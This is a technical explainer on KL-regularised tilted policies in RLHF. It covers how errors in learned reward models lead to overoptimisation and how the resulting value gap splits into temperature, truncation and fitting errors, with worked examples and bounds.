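# Error sources in learned reward models for tilted-policy optimisation, and how to bound them

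## Tilted policies and learned rewards

A tilted policy is a probability distribution over responses that shifts probability from a reference policy towards responses with high reward. The reference policy π_ref assigns a probability to each response x, and a reward function r assigns each response a number. The tilted policy's probability for x is π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where β > 0 is the temperature. The tilted policy stays close to the reference when the temperature is high and concentrates on the responses with the most reward as the temperature falls.

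Developers of language models arrive at this distribution when they fine-tune a model on human judgements, a practice called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The tilted policy is the exact solution to the optimisation problem they set. However, they estimate the reward in that problem from a finite set of judgements, and any error in the estimate enters the exponent. The resulting policy can therefore achieve less of the reward they wanted than the policy they would have obtained with the right reward function. Researchers disagree about how large this shortfall can get and what keeps it small, partly because they measure it in different ways.

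### From judgements to a policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers first train a language model on good examples of the task to get the reference policy. They then sample pairs of responses from it, ask people which response in each pair they prefer, and fit a reward model to the answers. A reward model is a neural network that maps a prompt and a response to a single number. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the policy so that its responses score well, while penalising it for moving away from the reference.

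*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used an early version of the pipeline, with sets of four responses instead of pairs. It either fixed the coefficient of the KL penalty or adjusted it to keep the policy at a chosen KL divergence from the original model. In one variant, people kept labelling new samples during training, and the reward model was periodically refitted to them.

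The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions over responses is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_x π(x)·log(π(x)/π_ref(x)).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The average is over responses from π, so the divergence is large when π often produces responses that the reference rarely produces. A policy that always gives one response, which the reference gives 5% of the time, has a divergence of log 20, or about 3.0. If the reference never produces that response, the divergence is infinite.

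For a single prompt, the developers' objective is then

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where E_π is the average over responses that π produces. Here β is a price: the amount of expected reward that must come in to justify one more unit of divergence. Actual training averages this objective over many prompts.

### The tilted solution

Let Z = Σ_x π_ref(x)·exp(r(x)/β) be the normalising constant, and call the tilted policy π_β:

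π_β(x) = π_ref(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x) = β·log(π_β(x)/π_ref(x)) + β·log Z. Put this in place of r in the objective. The terms in log π_ref cancel, and what remains is

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_β).

Only the last term depends on π. It vanishes when π = π_β and lowers the objective otherwise, so the tilted policy is the unique best policy and its score is β·log Z. The same line also gives the exact cost of using any other policy:

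J(π_β) − J(π) = β·KL(π‖π_β).

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states both facts in one lemma and calls the solution classical. Two divergences are easy to confuse here. The penalty in the objective measures a policy's divergence from the reference, while the shortfall measures its divergence from the tilted policy.

To see how the temperature works, suppose there are only three responses, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the reference produces them with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The figures below are rounded.

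| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Tilted, β = 2 | 0.561 | 0.330 | 0.109 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.400 | 0.389 | 0.211 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Tilted, β = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.350 | 0.517 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| Tilted, β = 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.912 | 1.91 | 2.54 |

The probability of drawing response C rises from one in twenty to nine in ten. The probability of the middling response B rises at first, then falls as C becomes more likely. This happens because the tilt multiplies the odds of C against A by exp(2/β), which is about 7 at β = 1 and about 3,000 at β = 0.25. The identity also holds in this example. At β = 1 the tilted policy scores log Z = 0.559, the reference scores 0.35, and the difference of 0.209 is the divergence of the reference from the tilted policy.

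As β falls to zero, all the probability goes to C. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and argue that nobody would want it from a language model even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They read the tilted policy as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On this reading, a fine-tuned model can go wrong because the target distribution is wrong or because training fails to reach it. Theory about reward error mostly assumes that training reaches the exact tilted policy for the learned reward.

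### Where the form comes from

The exponential weighting came from robotics, where it was used to turn unbounded rewards into the positive weights that a regression needed. *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (Peters and Schaal, 2007) presents an algorithm for robot arms to learn motor commands by practice. The algorithm tries out actions from the current policy, weights each one by a function of its reward, and refits the policy to the weighted actions by regression. The weighting function is τ·exp(−τr), which treats r as a cost, and the algorithm tunes the inverse temperature τ during learning. The paper does not use a KL penalty.

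The penalty derives from a constraint in *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010), which maximises expected return subject to a cap on the KL divergence from the observed data. The cap was meant to address the concern that a policy chosen purely for its observed return would abandon any state in which only bad actions had yet been tried. The solution multiplies the data distribution by exp(δ/η), where δ is the reward plus the resulting change in estimated future value, and η is the multiplier on the cap, which acts as a temperature. The starting policy mattered a good deal in simulated robot table tennis, where one that hit about 24% of balls could stall at about 39%, while a better one led to success rates of up to 59%.

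Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, wrote the weights of reward-weighted regression as exp(R/β), where R is the return. They replaced these with exp((R − V)/β), where V is the average return from the same state under the policy that collected the data. They derived the matching tilted policy from a constrained problem of the same kind. They also had to clip the weights because the exponential occasionally made some enormous.

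Work on language models took the penalty from related research on KL control. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) report in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that the 2019 fine-tuning paper mentioned the optimal policy without a derivation or citation, and they supply a proof that is essentially the substitution above. The form is still used. Zhang applies it to language-model agents trained on data from an out-of-date copy of the model, with that copy as the reference policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies it to an agent's whole trajectory instead of a single response.

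### What comparisons reveal about the reward

People who compare two responses do not report rewards, so fitting a reward to their choices takes an assumption about how the choices arise. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that there is a true reward r*, which nobody observes, and that a person prefers x₁ to x₂ with probability

P(x₁ ≻ x₂) = exp(r*(x₁)) / (exp(r*(x₁)) + exp(r*(x₂))) = σ(r*(x₁) − r*(x₂)),

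where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a coin flip. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The developer chooses the learned reward r̂ to make the observed choices as likely as possible, which means minimising

−(1/n)·Σ_i log σ(r̂(x_i⁺) − r̂(x_i⁻))

over the n comparisons, where x_i⁺ is the response that the person preferred and x_i⁻ the one they passed over.

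Only differences in reward enter this formula, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no comparison. It does not change the tilted policy either, because the extra factor exp(10/β) also multiplies every term of Z and cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove both facts and note that the added amount may vary from prompt to prompt. We therefore cannot determine from the data whether r̂ is off by a constant, but such an error does not affect the policy.

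Doubling every reward has the same effect on the tilt as halving the temperature, so in the three-response example it turns the β = 1 row into the β = 0.5 row. Comparisons reveal the scale of the rewards only through how often people choose the worse response. For example, doubling a lead of 1 raises the predicted chance of winning from 73% to 88%. If labellers are noisier than the Bradley–Terry model assumes for the true reward, the fitted rewards are too small, and the policy behaves as though its temperature were higher than the developer intended.

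Some methods do not use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (Rafailov et al.) writes the reward as β·log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) plus a constant and substitutes that expression into the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The constant cancels, so the developer can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. The reward is still learned, though implicitly, and can be wrong in the same ways as a separate reward model.

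### Why a small average error is not enough

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata et al., 2026) explains why a reward model should not be judged by the usual statistical test, its average error on data like those it was fitted to. Those data usually come from the reference policy, but the developer exponentiates the reward to build a new policy. The exponential can turn a mild error in a high-reward region into a large change in what the policy does.

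Suppose that 0, 1 and 2 are now the learned rewards for A, B and C, and that the model is right about A and B but overrates C, whose true reward is 0. The average absolute error under the reference is 0.05 × 2 = 0.10, which looks small. The next table compares the true reward earned by two policies tilted at the same temperature, one by the true reward and the other by the learned reward.

| β | Tilted by true reward | Tilted by learned reward | True reward lost |
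|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.389 | 0.087 |
| 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.350 | 0.361 |
| 0.25 | 0.948 | 0.084 | 0.864 |

The reward model is the same in every row. At β = 0.25, the policy gives response C 91% of the time, and its average error on its own responses is 1.82, compared with 0.10 for the reference. Its average true reward is a third of the reference's 0.25. Researchers call this decline overoptimisation.

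In the example, C would appear about fifty times in 1,000 draws from the reference, and a competent fit would catch the mistake. Real response spaces are vastly larger. A type of response with probability 1 in 10,000 will most likely not appear in 1,000 draws, so its fitted reward is an extrapolation. The tilt makes such a response as likely as one the reference gives almost always if its fitted reward is higher by β·log(10,000), which is 9.2 at β = 1 and only 2.3 at β = 0.25. Lowering the temperature β therefore allows smaller reward errors to take over the policy, and these errors occur where the developer has the least data.

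Overestimates do more damage than underestimates in this setting. If the reward model overrates a rare response, the policy may produce little else, whereas if it underrates one, the response stays rare and the policy misses the reward it would have added.

### Two ways to measure the loss

Call the true reward's tilt at the intended temperature β* the target policy, and the learned reward's tilt at the temperature β₂ that the developer actually uses the deployed policy. The value gap is the difference in true reward between them:

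value gap = E_target[r*(x)] − E_deployed[r*(x)].

Higuchi and colleagues work with this quantity. They compare against a policy at a positive temperature rather than the single best response, because in open-ended writing the desired behaviour is rarely one response. When the two temperatures are equal, the last column of the table above gives the value gap.

The regularised gap compares the two policies on the whole objective, penalty included. With r* as the reward and one temperature β for both policies, the identity from earlier gives it at once:

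regularised gap = β·KL(deployed‖target).

In *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026) use this gap to study learning over many rounds. They sum the gap across rounds and call the total "sampling regret". Ordinary regret instead measures each choice against the single best action.

Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh write the tilt as exp(βr), so their β is the inverse of the temperature and their version of the identity has 1/β in front of the divergence. Rafailov, Higuchi and Zhang all divide the reward by β, which makes β the temperature. A bound that grows with β in Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh's paper therefore gets worse as the temperature falls, and a reader who misses the change in notation will conclude the opposite.

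At equal temperatures a simple relation connects the gaps:

regularised gap = value gap + β·[KL(deployed‖π_ref) − KL(target‖π_ref)].

Either the value gap or the regularised gap can be larger. In the example with the overrated C, the deployed policy diverges more from the reference than the target does, so the regularised gap includes a penalty for the extra divergence. The regularised gaps at the three temperatures are 0.22, 0.68 and 1.22, against value gaps of 0.09, 0.36 and 0.86. For the opposite mistake, suppose the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, but the reward model scores every response the same, so the deployed policy is just the reference. At β = 1 the value gap is 0.46 but the regularised gap is only 0.21, because the deployed policy avoids the divergence penalty that the target incurs.

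The regularised gap cannot be negative because a KL divergence cannot be, but the value gap can. For example, a developer with a perfect reward model who deploys at β₂ = 0.5 instead of the target β* = 1 obtains a value of 1.38 instead of 0.81, so the value gap is −0.57. The value gap therefore combines the effects of the chosen temperature and a faulty reward. Higuchi and colleagues separate these effects by splitting the gap into a temperature error, a truncation error and a fitting error.

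## How the value gap splits into three errors

Higuchi and colleagues split the value gap by placing two more policies between the target and the deployed policy. One is the true reward's tilt at β₂. The other is the same tilt restricted to a bounded region of responses, with zero probability outside the region and the probabilities inside rescaled to sum to one. They also restrict the deployed policy to this region.

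Write V(π) for the expected true reward E_π[r*(x)], and let R be the radius of the region. Call the target π_β*, the two intermediate policies π_β₂ and π_β₂,R, and the deployed policy π̂. Adding and subtracting the values of the intermediate policies gives

V(π_β*) − V(π̂) = [V(π_β*) − V(π_β₂)] + [V(π_β₂) − V(π_β₂,R)] + [V(π_β₂,R) − V(π̂)].

The brackets are, in order, the temperature error, the truncation error and the fitting error. The intermediate values cancel, so the identity is exact for any rewards, temperatures and region.

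Only the fitting error depends on the learned reward. The other two errors depend on the reference policy, r*, β*, β₂ and R. Higuchi and colleagues therefore bound those two using the shape of the true reward near its maximum, and the fitting error using the reward model's prediction error.

### Why the region is bounded

The truncation is needed because Higuchi and colleagues' model has a Gaussian reference and polynomial rewards, and a fitted polynomial can grow too fast far from the data. Suppose the learned reward for a number u is −0.8u² + 0.001u⁴. The last term never exceeds 0.001 for u between −1 and 1, but at β₂ = 0.2 it contributes a factor exp(0.005u⁴) to the tilt, which eventually grows faster than the Gaussian density shrinks. The normalising constant is then infinite, so the tilted policy does not exist. Cutting off large values of u makes the constant finite. Higuchi and colleagues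 cut only in the directions that the rewards depend on, and they note that other kinds of network may not need the cut.

Language models have a rough counterpart in top-p sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of likely tokens whose total probability reaches p. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) considers a developer who estimates the normalising constant from top-p samples but still scores responses with the full reference policy. The error in the logarithm of the constant comes partly from the finite number of samples and partly from the change in the sampling distribution. Drawing more samples reduces only the first part.

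### A worked example

Let each response be a single number u, with reference distribution N(0,1) and true reward −u², so the best response is 0. The target temperature is β* = 0.1, but the developer deploys at β₂ = 0.2, restricts the policy to |u| ≤ 1, and uses the learned reward −0.8u².

The reference density is proportional to exp(−u²/2). Multiplying by exp(−u²/β) gives exp(−u²(1/2 + 1/β)), a Gaussian with mean zero and variance β/(β+2). The expected true reward is minus the variance. The variance is 1/21 (0.0476) at β = 0.1 and 1/11 (0.0909) at β = 0.2, so the temperature error is −0.0476 + 0.0909 = 0.0433.

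Cutting a Gaussian of variance s² at ±1 reduces its variance to

s²·[1 − 2aφ(a)/(2Φ(a) − 1)], with a = 1/s,

where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. For s² = 1/11, a is 3.317 and the bracket is 0.9892, so the variance falls to 0.0899. The truncation error is −0.0909 + 0.0899 = −0.0010.

The learned reward at β₂ = 0.2 multiplies the reference by exp(−0.8u²/0.2) = exp(−4u²). Without the cut, this gives a variance of 1/9. With the cut, a = 3, the bracket is 0.9733 and the variance is 0.1081. The fitting error is −0.0899 + 0.1081 = 0.0182.

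| Policy | Reward in the tilt | Temperature | Range | Expected true reward | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | −u² | 0.1 | all u | −0.0476 | |
| True reward at β₂ | −u² | 0.2 | all u | −0.0909 | 0.0433 |
| The same, truncated | −u² | 0.2 | \|u\| ≤ 1 | −0.0899 | −0.0010 |
| Deployed | −0.8u² | 0.2 | \|u\| ≤ 1 | −0.1081 | 0.0182 |

The drops sum to a value gap of 0.0605. More than two thirds of the gap comes from the choice of temperature, which a better reward model would not change.

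These shares depend on the order of the steps. Without the cut, raising the temperature first adds 0.0433 to the gap, and switching to the learned reward then adds 0.0202. If we switch to the learned reward first, at β = 0.1, that step adds 0.0112 and raising the temperature adds 0.0523. The total is the same in both orders. Higuchi and colleagues raise the temperature first, which has the advantage that the temperature error doesn't depend on the learned reward, so they can bound that error before anyone fits a model.

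### The errors can cancel

The truncation error is negative here because the cut raises the average reward. About 0.09% of draws from the true reward's tilt at β₂ fall outside the region, and their average reward is about −1.17, compared with the policy's average of −0.09. A cut that removed better-than-average responses would make the error positive. The temperature error is positive when β₂ is above β* and negative when it is below, because lowering the temperature of the true reward's tilt always raises the average true reward, unless the reward is constant. The fitting error can also have either sign.

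A bound that sums absolute values ignores cancellation between the errors. In the example, the absolute values sum to 0.0625 and the true gap is 0.0605, so the bound is only slightly loose. If the developer keeps the same reward model but deploys at β₂ = 0.08, the temperature error becomes −0.0092, the fitting error becomes 0.0092, and the truncation error is negligible. The value gap is then zero to four decimal places, but the absolute values sum to 0.0183.

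Higuchi and colleagues' final bounds are of this kind. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) also uses absolute values but applies them to a different quantity, the difference between the objective as a developer estimates it from samples and the objective under the true reward. The paper splits this difference into a sampling error, an error from the learned reward and an error from clipping the KL penalty. The split is an inequality from the start, so it gives an upper bound on the total and cannot show one error offsetting another.

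### A reward on the wrong scale

The gap closes at β₂ = 0.08 because the learned reward in this example is the true reward multiplied by 0.8. Multiplying every reward by a positive c divides the effective temperature by c, so if r̂ = c·r*, the learned reward's tilt at β₂ is the true reward's tilt at β₂/c. Deploying the learned reward at 0.2 is therefore the same as deploying the true reward at 0.25, and the fitting error of 0.0182 is the value lost by going from 0.2 to 0.25 inside the region. This fitting error is a temperature error, and the developer can remove it, along with the original temperature error, by deploying at c·β* = 0.08. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) use the same equivalence to simplify their proofs in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, dividing the reward by the KL weight and setting the weight to one.

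Noisy labelling is one source of such errors, because it shrinks the fitted rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates it by dividing every reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model by a labeller temperature T. A developer who assumes T = 1 when it is really 1.25 will, with enough data, learn 0.8 times the true reward. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which the preference probabilities predicted by Bradley–Terry fits drift towards 1. This inflates reward differences, so the policy behaves as though its temperature were lower than the developer chose.

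The developer cannot determine c from the comparisons because, as *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) points out, multiplying the reward weights and the labeller's temperature by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. That paper fixes the scale by convention, requiring the weights to sum to one. A target such as β* = 0.1 likewise has meaning only relative to the units chosen for the true reward.

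In practice, developers try several temperatures and compare the results, which is expensive if each one needs a new training run. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show how to avoid most of the retraining. The tilted policy at temperature β/λ is proportional to

π_ref(x)·(π_β(x)/π_ref(x))^λ,

so the reference and one trained policy determine all the others. In the example, λ = 2.5 would take the learned reward's untruncated tilt from 0.2 to 0.08 and recover the target exactly. For a language model, Liu and colleagues apply the formula token by token, which is an approximation and doubles the cost of generating text. They found that the results closely resembled those of retrained models, though in one demonstration the text began to lose coherence at λ = 10. *DeRaDiff* (2026) extends the method to image-generating diffusion models.

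Some training algorithms discard the scale. Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, note that shifting or rescaling all the rewards then has no effect, so a factor of 0.8 would drop out. Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO and Beyond*, analyse a version without clipping and find that, for very large groups, each update tilts the reference by the standardised reward. The effective temperature is then β times the standard deviation of the reward under the previous policy. This removes the scale error, but the developer no longer sets a single temperature, because it differs between prompts and changes during training. Vojnovic and Yun also note that GRPO's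 penalty, as usually implemented, acts like a KL divergence with its arguments reversed, so the resulting policy is not exactly an exponential tilt.

Retuning only repairs errors of scale. Suppose instead that the learned reward is −(u − 0.3)², which has the right shape but peaks in the wrong place. Without truncation, the expected true reward of its tilt is

−β/(β+2) − (0.6/(β+2))²,

which is −0.165 at β = 0.2 and rises towards −0.09 as the temperature falls to zero. The target earns −0.048, so a gap of at least 0.042 remains at every temperature.

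### What the split leaves out

Higuchi and colleagues make the usual assumption that training is exact. Li and colleagues criticise earlier theory for this assumption, arguing that it leaves out the benefits of the reinforcement learning process itself. Their own split has a term for optimisation error but none for a badly fitted reward, because they take the true rewards as known.

Adding one more intermediate policy to Higuchi and colleagues' identity would account for optimisation error. This fourth error would be the expected true reward of the learned reward's exact tilt minus that of the policy that training actually produced. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) uses a similar split for a procedure that draws a finite number of candidate responses and weights them by the exponential of their learned reward. The procedure approaches a tilted policy as the number of candidates grows. The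 paper compares the best policy with that limit, then the limit with the actual procedure.

This fourth error can be negative, because stopping short of the exact solution can limit the harm from an inaccurate reward model. In the earlier example where the learned reward for response C was too high, the exact tilt at β = 0.25 had a true reward of 0.084. If training toward this policy had reached only the β = 1 tilt, the true reward would have been 0.389.

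Experiments suggest that the route matters in practice too. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies reference resets, in which the developer periodically replaces the reference with the current policy and continues training. Each round multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(r̂/β), so k rounds of exact optimisation would give the tilt of the original reference at β/k. The learned reward in the experiments matched this prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with a single run at a lower β. The three-way split cannot explain this difference because it assigns both methods the same deployed policy.

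The split also has no term for a true reward that fails to capture what people want. Higuchi and colleagues model each label as r*(x) plus random noise that averages to zero, so they assume the labels are right on average. Suppose the labels average to −u² but responses near 0.5 would serve people best. A developer who learned −u² perfectly and deployed it at β* without truncation would have zero temperature, truncation and fitting error, but the responses would still centre on 0 rather than near 0.5.

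## Bounding the temperature and truncation errors

The temperature and truncation errors compare policies tilted by the true reward, so we can bound them without knowing anything about the fitted model. Both bounds depend on how much the true reward varies under the tilted policy. If all of a policy's responses have nearly the same reward, neither tilting it a little further nor cutting off some responses changes the average reward much.

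### The temperature error as an integral

Write λ = 1/β for the inverse temperature, and let

ψ(λ) = log Σ_x π_ref(x)·exp(λ·r*(x))

be the logarithm of the true reward's normalising constant. Its derivative is

ψ′(λ) = Σ_x r*(x)·π_ref(x)·exp(λ·r*(x)) / Σ_x π_ref(x)·exp(λ·r*(x)),

which is the expected true reward of the tilted policy, V(π_β). Differentiating again with the quotient rule gives

ψ″(λ) = E[r*(x)²] − (E[r*(x)])²,

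which is the variance of the true reward under the same policy. The temperature error is ψ′(1/β*) − ψ′(1/β₂), so it equals the integral of ψ″ between the two inverse temperatures:

temperature error = ∫ Var_λ[r*] dλ, from λ = 1/β₂ to λ = 1/β*.

Higuchi and colleagues start from this identity. The identity also implies that lowering the temperature cannot reduce the average true reward, because a variance is never negative. In the −u² example, the variance is 2/(1 + 2λ)², and integrating it from 5 to 10 gives 1/11 − 1/21 = 0.0433, the temperature error found earlier.

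The divergence from the reference grows along with the reward. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) shows that the derivative of the divergence with respect to the inverse temperature λ (written β in that paper) is λ times the variance. Dividing this by the derivative of the expected reward, which is the variance itself, shows that divergence grows at a rate of 1/β per unit of expected reward. This matches the earlier interpretation of β as the amount of reward that offsets one unit of divergence. In the example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the reward by 0.0433 and the divergence by 0.30, an average of about 7 units of divergence per unit of reward. The rate is 5 at the start of that interval and 10 at the end.

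For any reward whose values span a range of width M, the variance is at most M²/4, because no value is further than M/2 from the middle of the range. Hence

|temperature error| ≤ (M²/4)·|1/β* − 1/β₂|.

*Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* uses the same limit on the variance of a tilted distribution in a proof about sampling error. It gives a useful bound on the temperature error only when both temperatures are high. In the three-response example, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the variance limit M²/4 is 1. Lowering the temperature from 2 to 1 raises the expected reward by 0.26, and the bound is 0.5. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the expected reward by 0.52, but the bound is 2, which is trivial because the expected rewards of two policies can never differ by more than the reward range. The bound is loose at low temperatures because it does not account for the variance shrinking as the policy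 concentrates on the best responses.

### What happens near a maximum

To use that shrinkage, Higuchi and colleagues look at the shape of the reward near its peak. In their model the reward depends on a single number u. Suppose the reward peaks at u₀ with value B and falls by about c·t^(2p) at a small distance t from u₀, where c > 0 and p is a whole number. An ordinary rounded peak has p = 1, and a larger p means a flatter top.

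At low temperature β, nearly all the probability lies close to the peak, where the tilt at distance t from the peak is proportional to exp(−c·t^(2p)/β). Setting t = β^(1/(2p))·s measures distance in units that shrink with the temperature. The β then cancels, and the tilt becomes exp(−c·s^(2p)). The reference density hardly changes over such a short distance, so it can be treated as constant. In the new units, the distribution near the peak therefore no longer depends on the temperature.

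The shortfall from the best reward is B − r* = β·w, where w = c·s^(2p). Changing variables from s to w gives a density proportional to w^(1/(2p) − 1)·exp(−w). This is a gamma distribution with shape 1/(2p), whose mean and variance both equal 1/(2p). The policy's average shortfall is therefore about β/(2p), and the variance of its reward is about β²/(2p).

Substituting this variance into the integral, with β = 1/λ, gives

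|temperature error| ≈ (1/(2p))·|β* − β₂|.

The error now depends on the difference between the temperatures instead of between their inverses, so it stays small when both are low. The −u² example has p = 1, and the table shows how quickly the approximation becomes accurate.

| β₂ | β* | Temperature error | \|β* − β₂\|/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.1667 | 0.5000 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0433 | 0.0500 |
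| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0049 | 0.0050 |

When a reward has several equally high peaks, the probability near a peak of order p scales as β^(1/(2p)). This falls more slowly for flatter peaks, so all the probability concentrates near the flattest ones as the temperature β approaches zero. The bound that Higuchi and colleagues prove therefore has 1/(2p_max) as its leading constant, where p_max is the largest order among the highest peaks. The concentration can be slow. If one peak has p = 1 and another has p = 2, the ratio of their probabilities is proportional to β^(1/4), which is still 0.1 at β = 0.0001. The bound accounts for this with a correction to the constant that vanishes as a power of the temperature.

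The bound holds only for "sufficiently small" temperatures, and how small depends on the true reward, which the developer does not know. Suppose the reward has two rounded peaks, and one is higher by δ but starts with a thousandth of the other's weight. The two become equally likely at β = δ/log(1,000), or about 0.14δ. At that temperature, uncertainty over which peak a response comes from adds δ²/4 to the variance, about 24 times the β²/2 that the expansion predicts. The expansion becomes accurate only at temperatures low enough that the lower peak has lost nearly all its probability.

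### More directions, or finitely many responses

The constant is at most 1/2 because the reward depends on only one direction. *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin* (2026) covers optimisation in d dimensions, where each best point is a rounded peak in every direction. The shortfall then approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, scaled here by β/2, so its average is βd/2 and the constant is d/2. If the reward were minus the sum of squares of 1,000 independent coordinates, moving from β = 0.1 to 0.2 would increase the average shortfall by 43.3 instead of 0.0433.

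Peaks can also be flatter in some directions than in others. *Convergence rates of Gibbs measures with degenerate minimum* (2021) handles these by rescaling each direction at its own rate. When the reward falls as a separate power 2p_i along each direction i, the shortfalls add, and the constant is the sum of the 1/(2p_i). The temperature error therefore depends on how many features of a response affect the reward, and we cannot get that number for a language model from a single-direction model.

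With a finite set of responses, the error behaves differently. Suppose the best response has reference probability q and beats every other by at least Δ. The tilt multiplies its odds against each of the others by at least exp(Δ/β), so

shortfall from the best reward ≤ M·((1 − q)/q)·exp(−Δ/β).

*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves exponential convergence of this kind for decision problems with finitely many states and actions. In the three-response example, where there is a gap between the best response and the next best, halving β from 0.25 to 0.125 reduces the shortfall from 0.092 to 0.0017. At a smooth peak, halving a low temperature only roughly halves the shortfall, because there are always responses slightly worse than the best.

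A language model with a maximum response length has finitely many responses, so the exponential rate must apply at low enough temperatures, though these may be too low to matter. If q is one in a million and Δ is 0.1, the bound is smaller than M only when β is below about 0.007. At higher temperatures, where many responses are nearly as good as the best, the smooth approximation may describe the model better.

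### The truncation error

Let α be the tail mass, the probability that the true reward's tilt at β₂ gives to responses outside the region, and let m be that policy's average reward. The truncated policy's average is E[r*·1_in]/(1 − α), where 1_in is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. Subtract this from m, and use the fact that r* − m averages to zero over the whole space:

truncation error = E[(r* − m)·1_out]/(1 − α).

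This equals α/(1 − α) times the difference between the average reward outside the region and the overall average. The earlier figures for the −u² example, a tail mass of 0.00091 and a difference of −1.08, give −0.0010.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the numerator by the square root of the variance times the tail mass:

|truncation error| ≤ √(Var[r*]·α)/(1 − α).

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.0039, about four times the actual error. Since the numerator is the covariance of the reward with the event of falling outside, we can tighten the bound to √(Var[r*]·α/(1 − α)), though this barely changes it when α is small.

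As β₂ falls, the variance shrinks like β₂², so the bound shrinks in proportion to β₂ as long as 1 − α stays bounded away from zero. That condition can fail if the region excludes the best responses. Suppose the reward is −(u − 2)² and the region is |u| ≤ 1. As the temperature falls, the untruncated policy concentrates at u = 2, which has reward 0, while the truncated policy concentrates at u = 1, which has reward −1. The tail mass and the truncation error both tend to 1.

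Higuchi and colleagues therefore require the radius R to exceed the distance to each of the flattest highest peaks, and they prove that α then has a single upper bound below one across all temperatures. At high temperatures, α approaches the reference's tail mass, which is below one. As the temperature falls to zero, α approaches a weighted average of the probabilities of falling outside when u is at one of these peaks, which is also below one. On the closed range of temperatures between these extremes, α is continuous and never equals one, so it has a maximum below one.

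The tail mass need not fall to zero, even when the best value of u is well inside the region. The fitted network usually depends on directions that the true reward ignores, and the region is bounded in those directions too. Tilting by the true reward doesn't change the Gaussian distribution along them. With five relevant directions, R = 3 and the best u at zero, the tail mass falls only from about 11% under the reference to about 6% at zero temperature. The factor of β₂ in the proof comes from the variance alone, which makes the bound conservative, because whether a response falls outside the region then depends mostly on directions that don't affect its reward.

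### Why a polynomial reward needs the cut

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) gives the condition for a tilted policy to exist, which is that exp(r/β) has a finite average under the reference. A finite set of responses or a reward with an upper bound guarantees this. Higuchi and colleagues assume that the true reward has an upper bound, so its tilt exists at every temperature.

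The fitted reward has no such guarantee. The network is a weighted sum of polynomials, each bounded above, but the fit can give some of them negative weights. A negative weight turns a polynomial that falls to minus infinity into one that rises to plus infinity. If the fitted reward grows like a·u² with a > 0, its tilt of a standard Gaussian exists only when β exceeds 2a. If it has a positive u⁴ term, as in the earlier example, the tilt does not exist at any temperature.

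The cut solves this problem only if R is not too large. For the earlier fitted reward −0.8u² + 0.001u⁴ at β₂ = 0.2, multiplying the reference density by the tilt gives a density proportional to exp(−4.5u² + 0.005u⁴). With R = 29, nearly all the probability lies near zero, where the true reward is highest. With R = 31, nearly all of it lies at the edges, where the true reward −u² is about −961. The truncation error is negligible in both cases because it involves only the true reward's tilt, and the change appears entirely in the fitting error.

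### Replacing an uncertain reward with a tie

Cutting off a region has the same effect as setting the reward there to minus infinity. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use a milder alternative, which they call a truncated softmax policy. Their algorithm learns a reward that is linear in known features of the response. To score a response y, it draws a comparison response y′ from the reference and estimates the difference between their rewards. If the data provide too little information about that difference, the algorithm sets it to zero, treating the two rewards as equal. It then tilts the reference by the resulting score.

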